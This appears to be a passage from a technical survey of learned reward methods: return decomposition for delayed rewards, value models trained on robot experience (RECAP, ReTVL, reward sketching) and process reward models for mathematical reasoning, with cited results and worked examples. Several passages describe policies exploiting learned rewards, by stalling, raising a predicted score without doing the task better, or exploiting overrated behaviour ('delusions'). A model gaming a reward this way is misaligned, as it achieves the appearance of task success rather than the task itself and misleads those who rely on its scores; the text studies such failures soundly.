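IRCR can correct this with new episodes if the agent explores enough to try (d, b). If the rewards are additive, that episode would give a return of 11 and raise the mean for d to 7, above the mean for a. A model trained once on the stored episodes would still score a above d.

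### Long episodes and random subsequences

To compute the squared error for a single episode, a program has to run the reward network on every step. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, worked with simulated robots whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and with the video game Pong, where an episode can exceed 20,000. Their method picks $K$ steps at random, adds up the predicted rewards for those steps and multiplies by $T/K$ to estimate the total:

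$$L_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(G(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

$I$ is the random set of steps. On the simulated robots, Ren and colleagues used $K = 64$ and four episodes per batch. A batch then takes 256 evaluations of the network, about a quarter of the number needed for one full episode of 1,000 steps.

The estimated total is right on average but varies from one sample to the next, and squaring the error turns that variation into a penalty. Ren and colleagues show that

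$$L_K(\theta) = L(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[T^2\, \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. The last factor is 1 when $K = 1$ and falls to 0 when $K = T$. At $K = 64$ and $T = 1000$ it is about 0.015. Training therefore prefers rewards that vary little from step to step, and the preference is stronger for smaller $K$.

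With $K = 1$ and episodes of equal length, the best solution is the mean return divided by $T$, which is the same as averaging except for the scale. In the three-episode example, this gives a 3, b 5, c 0.5 and d 0, so the rewards for (a, b) add up to 8 instead of 10. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the randomised method as a bridge between averaging and full decomposition.

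The penalty helps with the ambiguity in the three episodes. This ambiguity is far worse in practice, where there may be one return for every thousand steps. Many reward functions fit such data, and Ren and colleagues point out that some of them would be little use for training a policy. A smooth reward function is a reasonable default for a running robot, which earns some reward at almost every step.

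It is a worse default for the cup. Suppose a model gives 1 at the moment the cup comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at the other 199 steps, exactly like the original reward. With $K = 20$, one sample in ten includes that moment and gives an estimated total of 10, while the others give 0. The average squared error is 9, even though the rewards over the full episode sum to the correct return. A model that gives 0.005 to every step of a successful episode would have no error, provided it could tell successful episodes from failures at every step. A designer who expects the reward to come at a few moments should use a larger $K$ or remove the penalty. Ren and colleagues describe how to remove it by estimating the variance from the sampled steps and subtracting that estimate.

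### Rewards from changes in a prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the return of the whole episode at every step, from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. If the predicted return rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the robot gets a firm grip on the cup, the reward for that step is 0.4. If the prediction then falls to 0.1 because the cup slips, the reward is −0.6.

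The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, so it can remember that the robot rinsed the cup. One could also subtract consecutive predictions of a network that sees only the current state and action, such as a value function, but that network makes each prediction from scratch, and its errors show up as false rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an LSTM's errors are more likely to cancel, because consecutive predictions share the same memory.

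For the three episodes, a perfect predictor would estimate the return as 6 after a and 0 after d. If the first prediction counts as the reward for the first step, a gets a reward of 6 and d gets 0. Step b then gets 4 after a, while step c gets −4 after a and 0 after d. The rewards in each episode add up to its return, and the reward for c depends on what came before it.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that dividing up the return in this way leaves the best policies unchanged as long as each episode's rewards still add up to its original return. To ensure this, they add any remaining prediction error as an extra reward at the end, which requires the true return of each new episode. The correction is therefore impossible when a stored model scores episodes that have no measured return. The rewards then add up to the network's final prediction, which a policy might raise without doing the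 task any better.

### Experiments with delayed rewards

Experiments with these methods test them as substitutes for a dense reward, not for human feedback. In most of them, researchers take a task with a programmed reward at every step, hide the individual rewards, and give the agent only their total at the end of the episode. The return is therefore an exact sum of per-step rewards, as decomposition assumes. The researchers then measure success by the same programmed reward, without testing whether people would approve of the behaviour.

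Gangwani and colleagues tested averaging on simulated robots that have to move forward. The table shows average returns over five runs, with standard deviations. TD3 and SAC are standard algorithms for controlling robots, and the two SAC versions use common techniques for passing a late reward back to earlier steps.

| Method | Hopper (one leg) | Half-Cheetah (two legs) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, ten-step returns | 626 ± 281 | −42 ± 29 |
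| SAC, λ-returns | 566 ± 101 | −112 ± 206 |
| TD3, return at the end only | 235 ± 37 | −123 ± 50 |
| TD3, averaged rewards | 2,981 ± 114 | 6,844 ± 918 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward, but the gap between them is very large. On a simulated arm that has to insert a peg into a hole, SAC scored 160 with averaged rewards and 104 with the original reward, which came only at the end of the episode. A random policy scored 90, so SAC had learned very little from the original reward. Gangwani and colleagues also found that learning was faster with averaged rewards than with a Transformer network trained to decompose the return, on the tasks where they had results for both.

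Ren and colleagues compared their randomised method with averaging, RUDDER and two other ways of learning a reward, on similar tasks and with 30 runs for each. Their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies. The version with the variance penalty beat the version without it on most tasks, so the smoothing seems to be a benefit in addition to the saving in computation. Larger values of $K$ generally did better than very small ones, but raising $K$ above 64 helped only marginally except on Half-Cheetah, where episodes always run to full length. The method came first in three of four Atari games and lost to averaging in the fourth, RoadRunner. Ren and colleagues suggest that averaging did well there because it does not have to train a reward network to interpret images.

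RUDDER did best on small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90 per cent of the best expected return. RUDDER needed far fewer than the other methods, and its advantage grew rapidly as the delay increased.

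RUDDER's results on 52 Atari games are less clear. Adding it to PPO, another standard algorithm, led to faster learning than PPO alone in 32 games and a higher final score in 29. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight. The improvement was largest in four games that the researchers had selected for their long delays, including Bowling. The researchers say that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, and that its LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. Ren and colleagues note that it needs fresh episodes from the current policy, which is a serious drawback for anyone who has only old recordings.

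These methods rank differently from paper to paper. Averaging beat a decomposition network in tests by Gangwani and colleagues but lost to one in tests by Ren and colleagues. It then did poorly in a 2025 comparison, also built on TD3. In each paper, the proposed method performed best, so a designer would do well to try both decomposition and averaging, which takes almost no effort to try, on the task at hand.

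### Methods from 2025

Newer work keeps the basic idea of fitting rewards to a total and tries to make the fit more reliable. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, have the network predict a normal distribution for each step's reward, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, instead of a single number. To get a target for step $i$, they draw a reward for every other step from its predicted distribution and subtract the sum from the return. If the result is $\tilde r_i$, the loss for the step is

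$$\ell_i = \log \sigma_i + \frac{(\tilde r_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

A larger $\sigma_i$ reduces the penalty for an error but raises the first term, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma_i$ equals the size of the error. Steps with unpredictable rewards then have less influence on the fit. If every $\sigma_i$ is 1 and the other steps contribute their means without noise, training minimizes the ordinary squared error.

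Xiao and Jiao tested this method on six simulated tasks and report faster learning and higher returns than with the randomised method, their only baseline. They attribute the improvement to the method capturing dependence between steps. In Hopper, for example, the correlation between one step's reward and the next is 0.92. But a robot that is running fast now will probably be running fast a tenth of a second later, so its rewards would be correlated even if each depended only on the current state. The predicted mean still depends on a single state and action, so this model could not account for the rinsed cup either. Better handling of noise seems at least as likely to explain the improvement. Tests on Reacher or Pusher, where the correlation is close to zero, could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the six tasks included neither.

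Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, use a language model to narrow down what the reward can depend on. Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of the numbers that make up the state. The model writes several versions of a program that computes a few relevant quantities, then combines them into an improved one. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, these quantities included its height and its stability. LaRe runs the program on random states and returns any error messages to the language model until the code works. A small network then turns the quantities into a reward, and ordinary return decomposition trains it:

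$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(G(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_\psi(\phi(s_t,a_t))\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the program and $f_\psi$ is the network. For the humanoid, the program reduced 376 numbers to about six on average, and the average correlation between a single number and the true per-step reward rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With fewer inputs, the network has fewer ways to fit the returns by accident. Qu and colleagues prove tighter error bounds from this, if the chosen quantities are enough to determine the reward.

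The experiments tested LaRe on four simulated robots, with five runs for each method. Adding the program improved both plain decomposition and the randomised version without the variance penalty. These comparisons are the most informative because the program is the main difference within each pair. LaRe also beat the other methods in games where teams of 6 to 30 agents cooperate or chase one another. In these games, the return must be divided among agents as well as steps.

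On some tasks, LaRe did better than training on the true per-step reward. Qu and colleagues think this is because the language model's output includes factors that the programmed reward leaves out, such as stability. However, the network learns from the return alone, so stability can affect the learned reward only to the extent that it helps predict the return. The learned reward may instead be easier for the policy to learn from.

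The language model, not the returns, determines which quantities the program includes. The automatic check confirms that the code runs, but not that it includes the right quantities. If the program for the cup ignored contact with the wall, and a designer later subtracted a penalty for scratching from the returns, the reward model could not assign the penalty to the scratch. Someone therefore has to read the code, which is much easier than inspecting a network's weights. LaRe also needs states made of labelled numbers, so it could use the robot's joint positions but not its camera images.

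## Training on the return still to come in robot experience

Return decomposition has to spread one number over all the steps of an episode. If the store shows when each reward arrived, there is a simpler target. Each moment has its own return still to come, and a designer can train a network $V_\theta$ to predict it from the state at that moment:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V_\theta(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\right]$$

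Robotics researchers often use a reward of −1 for every step until the task is finished, so the return still to come is minus the number of steps remaining. If a cup reaches the shelf at step 150, the target is −50 at step 100 and −1 at step 149. The episode supplies 150 targets, and the only label required is that the attempt succeeded.

### Whose future the model predicts

The network learns the average return that followed each state, which depended on who or what was controlling the robot. It therefore approximates the value function of the data-collecting policy, $V^\mu$, rather than a neutral measure of how good the state is. If the operators always paused for three seconds before releasing the cup, every state before the pause would look 30 steps further from success than it needs to be.

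Mixing data from several sources can even reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose skilled operators succeed 90 per cent of the time after gripping a cup by its handle and 80 per cent after gripping it by the rim, while unskilled operators succeed 40 and 30 per cent of the time. The handle grip is better for both groups, but if unskilled operators made nine in ten of the recorded handle grips and skilled operators made nine in ten of the rim grips, the average success rate is 45 per cent after a handle grip and 75 per cent after a rim grip. A model whose inputs don't reveal who was in control will therefore score the rim grip higher.

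The return predicted after a mistake also depends on how well the data-collecting policy recovers. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, that expected return can stay high after a robot undoes its own progress if it is likely to recover. If the operators usually picked a dropped cup straight up again, dropping it lowers the predicted return only a little, though a person watching might take the drop more seriously.

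If the reward at every step were the predicted return itself, a robot could gain by stalling. For example, if success gives a return of 1, a robot holding the cup above the table might have a predicted return of 0.8, and it could collect 0.8 per step for as long as it kept holding the cup. Robot systems therefore tend to use changes in the prediction as the reward, as RUDDER does.

### A reward from the fall in predicted steps

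Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started from PaLI, a model with 3 billion parameters pretrained on images and text. They trained it on recorded demonstrations to imitate the operator's actions and to predict how many steps remained until a stated goal. The prediction is a probability for each possible number of steps, and $d(o,g)$ is its average for the camera images $o$ and the goal $g$. The robot then practises, with the reward

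$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

If the predicted number of steps falls from 50 to 48 as the arm lifts the cup, the reward is 2.

The predictions can be sensitive to details such as how the robot grips an object. In a simulated task, one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. During one attempt the robot dropped the peg, and the predicted number of steps rose. The prediction stayed high when the robot picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible. When the robot dropped the peg a second time, the prediction fell, because it could now grip the peg properly.

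The system also uses this prediction to end episodes. It counts an episode as a success once $d(o,g)$ falls to a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this much more reliable than training the model to classify success directly. Episodes also end at a time limit or when a human operator stops them. Without a success detector, much of the new data would show the robot idle after it had finished the task.

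During practice, one copy of the model is the policy, and a frozen copy computes the rewards, so nobody scores the attempts. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm makes each action more likely in proportion to the discounted return that followed it, then discards the batch.

Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this reward keeps the policy near states that the demonstrators handled well. Since $V^\mu = -d$, the reward is the gain in the demonstrators' value function. For an episode that ends in success, the discounted rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to

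$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, V^\mu(o_{i+1}, g) \;-\; V^\mu(o_t, g)$$

The first term is roughly a weighted average of the values of the states to come. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the experiments, the next seven states carry just over half the weight. An action therefore scores well if it soon leads to states from which the demonstrators were close to finishing. The second term does not depend on the action and reduces noise in training.

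A policy trained this way can become faster than the demonstrators. In a small test, the demonstrations showed a point passing through five unnecessary waypoints before heading for its target. A policy that imitated them copied the detours, while practice with the learned reward brought the paths close to optimal.

The argument holds only where the predictions are close to $V^\mu$, which requires stored examples of similar states. If the network's prediction for an unfamiliar state is too low, the reward will draw the policy towards that state. Ghasemipour and colleagues identify failures outside the data as a key difficulty. They also found that success rates can decline if practice continues after they peak, and do not know why.

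### What the practising robots achieved

Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes blocks around a table to follow instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". The dataset for the simulated version contains 181,020 human demonstrations. The researchers trained on part of the data, then let the robots practise moving one block to another.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Amount of practice |
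|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks, 10% of the demonstrations | 45% | 75% | 10% more robot time |
| Real blocks, 20% or 80% of the demonstrations | about 62–63% | about 87–88% | about 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots |
| Real robot pushing a banana | about 63% | about 85% | about 8 hours on 2 robots |

In the simulation, training on eight times as many demonstrations, without practice, raised success only to 60 per cent. On the real robots, one person watched the whole group and stepped in when a block fell off the table or a station had gone several minutes without a reshuffle. The banana had never appeared in the demonstrations. It tends to spin when pushed, and the policy learned to push it at the middle or the tips.

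On the simulated peg task, 5,000 demonstrations plus 2,500 practice episodes gave better results than 10,000 demonstrations. The cameras could not show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the researchers added a small bonus from the simulator's success check, which means the result doesn't depend on the learned reward alone.

The results depended heavily on pretraining. When the researchers replaced only the reward model with the same network trained from scratch, practice brought little meaningful improvement with 10 or 20 per cent of the demonstrations. A reward model whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately did better, but with 80 per cent of the demonstrations it still produced worse policies than the full PaLI model did with 20 per cent. A small network trained on a few hundred recordings is therefore unlikely to match the figures in the table.

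### RECAP and labels for stored actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe RECAP, a recipe that the company Physical Intelligence used to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. It also predicts the time to success but learns from failures too. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

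Amin and colleagues say only that $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large enough to give failed episodes low values. The size of this penalty determines how much extra time a robot should take to avoid a failure, so someone has to decide what size suits the task. Suppose a quick way of shelving a cup succeeds 80 per cent of the time in 60 steps, a careful way succeeds 95 per cent of the time in 90 steps, and failures of either kind take 100 steps. With a penalty of 100, the quick way has a higher value (−88) than the careful way (−95.5). Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes the careful way better, with a value of −140.5 compared with −268 for the quick way.

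The value model is a network with 670 million parameters, initialised from a pretrained model of images and text. It is trained on the returns that followed each moment in the data, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the value function of the policy that collected the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a method that could estimate the value of other policies would be better in principle, but they found theirs simple and highly reliable. After each round of data collection, they retrain the value model on everything recorded for the task, so the policy it evaluates is a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot's policy.

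The value model then rates the recorded actions. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the model expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

When RECAP trains on a particular task, $N$ is 50. If the predicted time to success falls by 50 steps over those 50 steps, the advantage is 0, because the robot worked at its usual pace. If it falls by 70, the advantage is 20. The reward that Ghasemipour and colleagues used would add up to 50 in the first case, because it does not subtract the time spent.

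A threshold turns each advantage into a positive or negative label. About 30 per cent of the demonstration data counts as positive during pretraining, as does generally about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts in later rounds. The policy trains on all the recorded actions by imitation, with the label as an extra input, so it learns what both better and worse actions look like. When the robot works, the system sets the label to positive.

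RECAP never maximises the output of its value model directly. If the model overrates a clumsy grasp, some clumsy grasps in the dataset get the wrong label and the policy imitates them a little too often. If the output were the policy's reward, training could also lead the policy to new behaviour that the model overrates even more. Some overrated behaviour can still build up over repeated rounds of RECAP, because the policy produces the next batch of data, but a person also judges whether each new episode succeeded.

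Amin and colleagues also used the same data to train a policy with PPO, which raises the probability of actions with high advantages. They had to restrict PPO's updates tightly to keep training stable, and the resulting policy completed far fewer laundry tasks per hour than the one trained with RECAP. The comparison somewhat disadvantages PPO, which normally needs fresh data from the current policy.

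### Gains from RECAP and the human work behind them

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Adding the robot's own experience and human corrections more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained on demonstrations for the task. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry.

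Much of the new experience included human help. For the varied laundry, the team collected 450 episodes for evaluation and 287 with corrections, in which an operator took over the arms to prevent or repair a mistake. For espresso, it collected 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections. RECAP labels every correction as positive because it assumes the expert's actions are good. The gains on these tasks therefore reflect both the value model and several hundred expert demonstrations of how to recover.

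The best evidence for the value model comes from folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot improved without corrections. Throughput rose by about 50 per cent over two rounds of 300 attempts each. Box assembly, which used corrections, got slower after the first round but reached twice its original throughput after the second.

In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the paper's main text, this took no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so their contribution is unclear. In either case, the returns reflected a human standard through the success label, because people had decided that the collar mattered.

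RECAP still relies on people to label outcomes, make corrections and reset the scene. In the evaluations, raters judged several aspects of quality, and the team combined their answers into one success label. A 200-second attempt, in which the robot receives 10,000 commands, therefore gets only one label.

### An earlier approach with human sketches

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, also used a learned reward to label a large store of robot experience, but trained it on human judgements. An annotator moved through a video and drew a curve showing how close the robot seemed to its goal, labelling hundreds of frames a minute. The researchers trained a network on these curves, used it to score more than 400 hours of recordings, and then trained new policies on the scored recordings without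 running the robot.

The robot's controller ran at ten steps a second, so 400 hours of recordings contain about 14.4 million steps. Even at 500 frames a minute, sketching all of them would take 480 hours, longer than the recordings. Annotators sketched only a subset of the episodes for each task.

Sketches allow old recordings to be reused for new tasks. A video of a robot lifting a green block has no recorded return for stacking that block on a red one, but a person can still judge whether the robot came closer to stacking it. Returns can be used this way only if someone can recover the new task's outcome from the recording. However, Cabi and colleagues say that people would find it hard to sketch tasks where speed matters, whereas a return based on elapsed time measures speed exactly.

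A sketch also depends much less on the policy that collected the data, because the annotator can give a well-placed block a high score even if the robot later knocks it over. Rewards learned from human labels were still unreliable in places. Early policies often exploited high predicted rewards for unwanted behaviour, which Cabi and colleagues called "delusions". People then sketched some of the episodes that showed the problem and retrained the reward model, usually repeating the cycle two or three times for each task.

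### Failures and slow successes in the store

The dataset behind those sketches included random behaviour, attempts at other tasks and human demonstrations, about 15 per cent of which failed. By contrast, Liang and colleagues note that the large collections of human-operated robot data consist mostly of successes.

A model trained only on successes predicts how long an attempt will take if it succeeds. Suppose tossing a cup onto a shelf works three times in ten and takes 20 steps, while carrying it there works nine times in ten and takes 60. The model rates the toss higher because it takes fewer steps. If the training data also includes failures of the same lengths, each with a penalty of 1,000, the values are −720 for the toss and −160 for carrying.

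Demonstrations that include recoveries from mistakes can partly make up for a lack of failed attempts. The demonstrations for the simulated peg task were all successful, but Ghasemipour and colleagues allowed up to 1,500 steps for each so that the robot could recover from mistakes. The model could therefore learn that dropping the peg delays completion, but it had no examples in which the robot never picked the peg up again. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest collecting attempts by robot policies and labelling them for the step predictor, much as Amin and colleagues do in RECAP.

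A designer could also create failures artificially. Playing a video of a success backwards shows progress being lost, but Liang and colleagues point out that real failures, such as dropping an object, happen forwards in time. Simulated failures depend on the simulator's physics and on which mistakes its programmer thought of. The policy's own attempts are closer to what the reward model will have to judge, but they cover only the mistakes that this policy makes.

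The model can learn which ways of working waste time by comparing slow successes with quick ones. If every recorded attempt took about 150 steps, it could predict well just by recognising how far the task had got. Demonstrations of T-shirt folding had produced reliable but slow policies, so the RECAP team labelled only about the fastest-improving 10 per cent of the data as positive. That approach needs some variation in speed. It also penalises slowness, so a robot that moves a full cup slowly to avoid spilling will get a worse score unless spilling counts as a failure.

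### Retries that look like progress

Even when the stored data contains many mistakes, the model can learn the wrong lesson from them if every attempt ends well. Suppose the arm is about to place a block. In nine episodes out of ten it finishes 20 steps later, but in the tenth it misaligns the block, starts again and finishes after 60 steps. Ten steps into that episode, the block is misaligned and 50 steps remain, so the target has improved from −60 to −50 while the robot was making its mistake. The mistake is visible only when those 50 steps are compared with the average from the earlier state, which is 24 steps across all ten episodes. The model therefore needs enough similar episodes to learn that misalignment makes things worse.

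Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, address this problem with ReTVL (retry-supervised value learning). An annotator marks the moment when each correction begins. The model learns from pairs of moments to assign a lower value around the mark than shortly before or after it. Away from the marks, it learns to predict what fraction of a successful episode has passed. Pairs that include moments far from a mark count for less, because it is often unclear when a mistake began.

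Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm and compared it with their own version of RECAP's value model. They trained each model on 30 episodes per task. Both models perfectly separated successful from failed episodes on recordings kept out of training. They also measured whether each model gave the state before a mistake a higher value than the state where correction began. ReTVL scored 0.740 and the RECAP-style model 0.296, but this measure favours ReTVL, which had trained on that ordering.

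The policies provide a fairer test. Each value model weighted the actions in a separate set of 80 or 200 episodes by how much the value rose, and a policy learned to imitate the weighted actions. An action with an average rise got a weight of 0.5. The RECAP-style model gave actions that annotators had marked as bad an average weight of 0.54, roughly the same as an average action. ReTVL gave them an average weight of 0.11.

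| Task | Equal weights | RECAP-style value | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance could explain the difference between the two value models on any single task. The averages of 62.5 and 80 per cent, and ReTVL's lead on every task, are better evidence of an improvement. The comparison is weaker evidence about RECAP as a whole, which uses far more data and labels actions instead of weighting them. Ordinary averaging over thousands of episodes would probably reveal many of the mistakes that 30 episodes do not.

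When Qin and colleagues only lowered the progress targets around each retry and trained by ordinary prediction, the model scored 0.486 at ordering the states around mistakes, well below ReTVL's 0.740. The comparisons between moments therefore seem to account for most of the improvement, but they require a person to timestamp every retry. The method also assumes that things get worse before a correction and better afterwards, which may not be true when a robot tries a second grip to explore or makes a correction that fails. Qin and colleagues have not yet tested the model as a reward for a robot that continues to practise.

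## Replacing human step labels in mathematical reasoning

Mathematics offers a more direct test of the substitution than robotics does, because researchers have labelled solution steps both by hand and by the returns that followed, in each case to train a process reward model. Such a model scores every step of a solution, not only the final answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the solution is the episode, the problem and the steps so far are the state, and the next step is the action.

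A program can check a final answer without a learned model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes how training language models directly on such checks has greatly improved their mathematics and coding. A process reward model therefore has to do more than check answers. It can score unfinished solutions and solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, and it should catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

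### PRM800K and its human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. It contains 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), neutral (valid but misleading or unhelpful) or negative. The reward model learned only from the labels up to the first mistake in each solution.

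A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as many labels to train an equally good reward model.

The finished model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, clearly beating both an outcome reward model and a majority vote among the answers. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome model and 61.3 per cent for the vote.

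### Math-Shepherd's labels from repeated attempts

Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate step labels. Later the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed one. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can estimate by trying:

1. A language model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer.
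2. A program cuts the solution after a given step and discards the rest.
3. A second language model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times from that point.
4. The program compares each final answer with the known one and counts the matches, $K$.
5. The step gets the label $K/N$. After the program has done this for every step of many solutions, a reward model learns to predict the labels.

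Suppose six of eight continuations from step 3 of a solution reach the right answer, but only one of eight from step 4 does. The labels are 0.75 and 0.125, which suggests that step 4 made the solution worse.

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH. Nobody had to read the steps, although people had written the problems and reference answers.

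At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs fewer because it looks only for the first mistake and finds it by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If none reaches the correct answer, it searches the first half, and otherwise the second. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. The search assumes that the completer can reach the correct answer from any step before the mistake, but not from the mistake onward.

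### Why the label is an average return

Let the reward be 1 at the end of a solution with the right answer and 0 everywhere else, without discounting. The return $G^{(j)}$ of continuation $j$ is then 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G^{(j)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{N}\right] = V^{\mu}(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the problem with the first $i$ steps and $\mu$ is the completer. The label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the completer's value function, the same kind of quantity that value models learn in robotics. Mathematics makes it easier to estimate, because a language model can restart from exactly the same state as often as the computing budget allows. A robot's recordings usually contain one future for each moment.

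Eight continuations still give a rough estimate. If six succeed, the label is 0.75 and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

A step with a true success rate of 0.5 produces six or more successes in eight continuations about 14 per cent of the time, so it can get the same label as a much better step. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. Training also averages out some of the noise.

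Many researchers instead use a hard label, which is 1 if any of the $N$ continuations succeeds and 0 if none does. This is the best return among the attempts, not the average. A step with a success rate of $p$ is labelled 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If the completer succeeds from a step only one time in ten, the step still has a 57 per cent chance of being labelled 1 when $N = 8$.

### The error that more samples do not remove

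A person labelling a step judges whether it is correct, but the completer's success rate also depends on how good the completer is. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this as the difference between a process reward model, which judges whether a step is correct, and a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the answer from that step.

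Let $y$ be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The expected squared error of the label is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{K}{N} - y\right)^2\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (p-y)^2$$

Sampling more continuations shrinks only the first term. If the completer solves a very hard problem one time in ten after a correct first step, then with eight continuations the first term is about 0.01 and the second is 0.81. A million continuations would measure the completer's success rate almost perfectly, but the label for this correct step would still be about 0.1. A wrong step gets too high a label if the completer tends to notice the mistake and fix it.

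In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on Monte Carlo labels and give examples of it scoring a correct step too low and an incorrect step too high. One solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, and the model scored that step 40.3 out of 100, although it had given 90.8 to a similar conversion just before. Another solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and the model scored that step 88.9. These scores are the trained model's predictions, not the Monte Carlo labels, so faults in training may have contributed to the errors.

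Estimates of how often the labels are wrong vary with the difficulty of the mathematics. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86 per cent of the time at $N = 4$. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations, as expected for hard labels, because a step with a success rate of 5 per cent gets a label of 1 about 19 per cent of the time with four continuations and 96 per cent of the time with 64. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven language models with the human labels in PRM800K and found that only 61 to 67 per cent were right. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the smallest. PRM800K has harder problems than GSM8K, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately filled it with convincing mistakes.

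In software testing, people who reviewed 450 step labels for *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) corrected 46 of them, or about 10 per cent. Because they were correcting existing labels, they probably agreed with more of them than if they had labelled the steps from scratch. The paper's method compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it, so a good step in a difficult task doesn't get a low label merely because the task is difficult.

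### Human, Monte Carlo and language-model labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight continuations per step and once by asking a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, whether each step was correct. They also trained on the human labels in PRM800K and on the published Math-Shepherd data.

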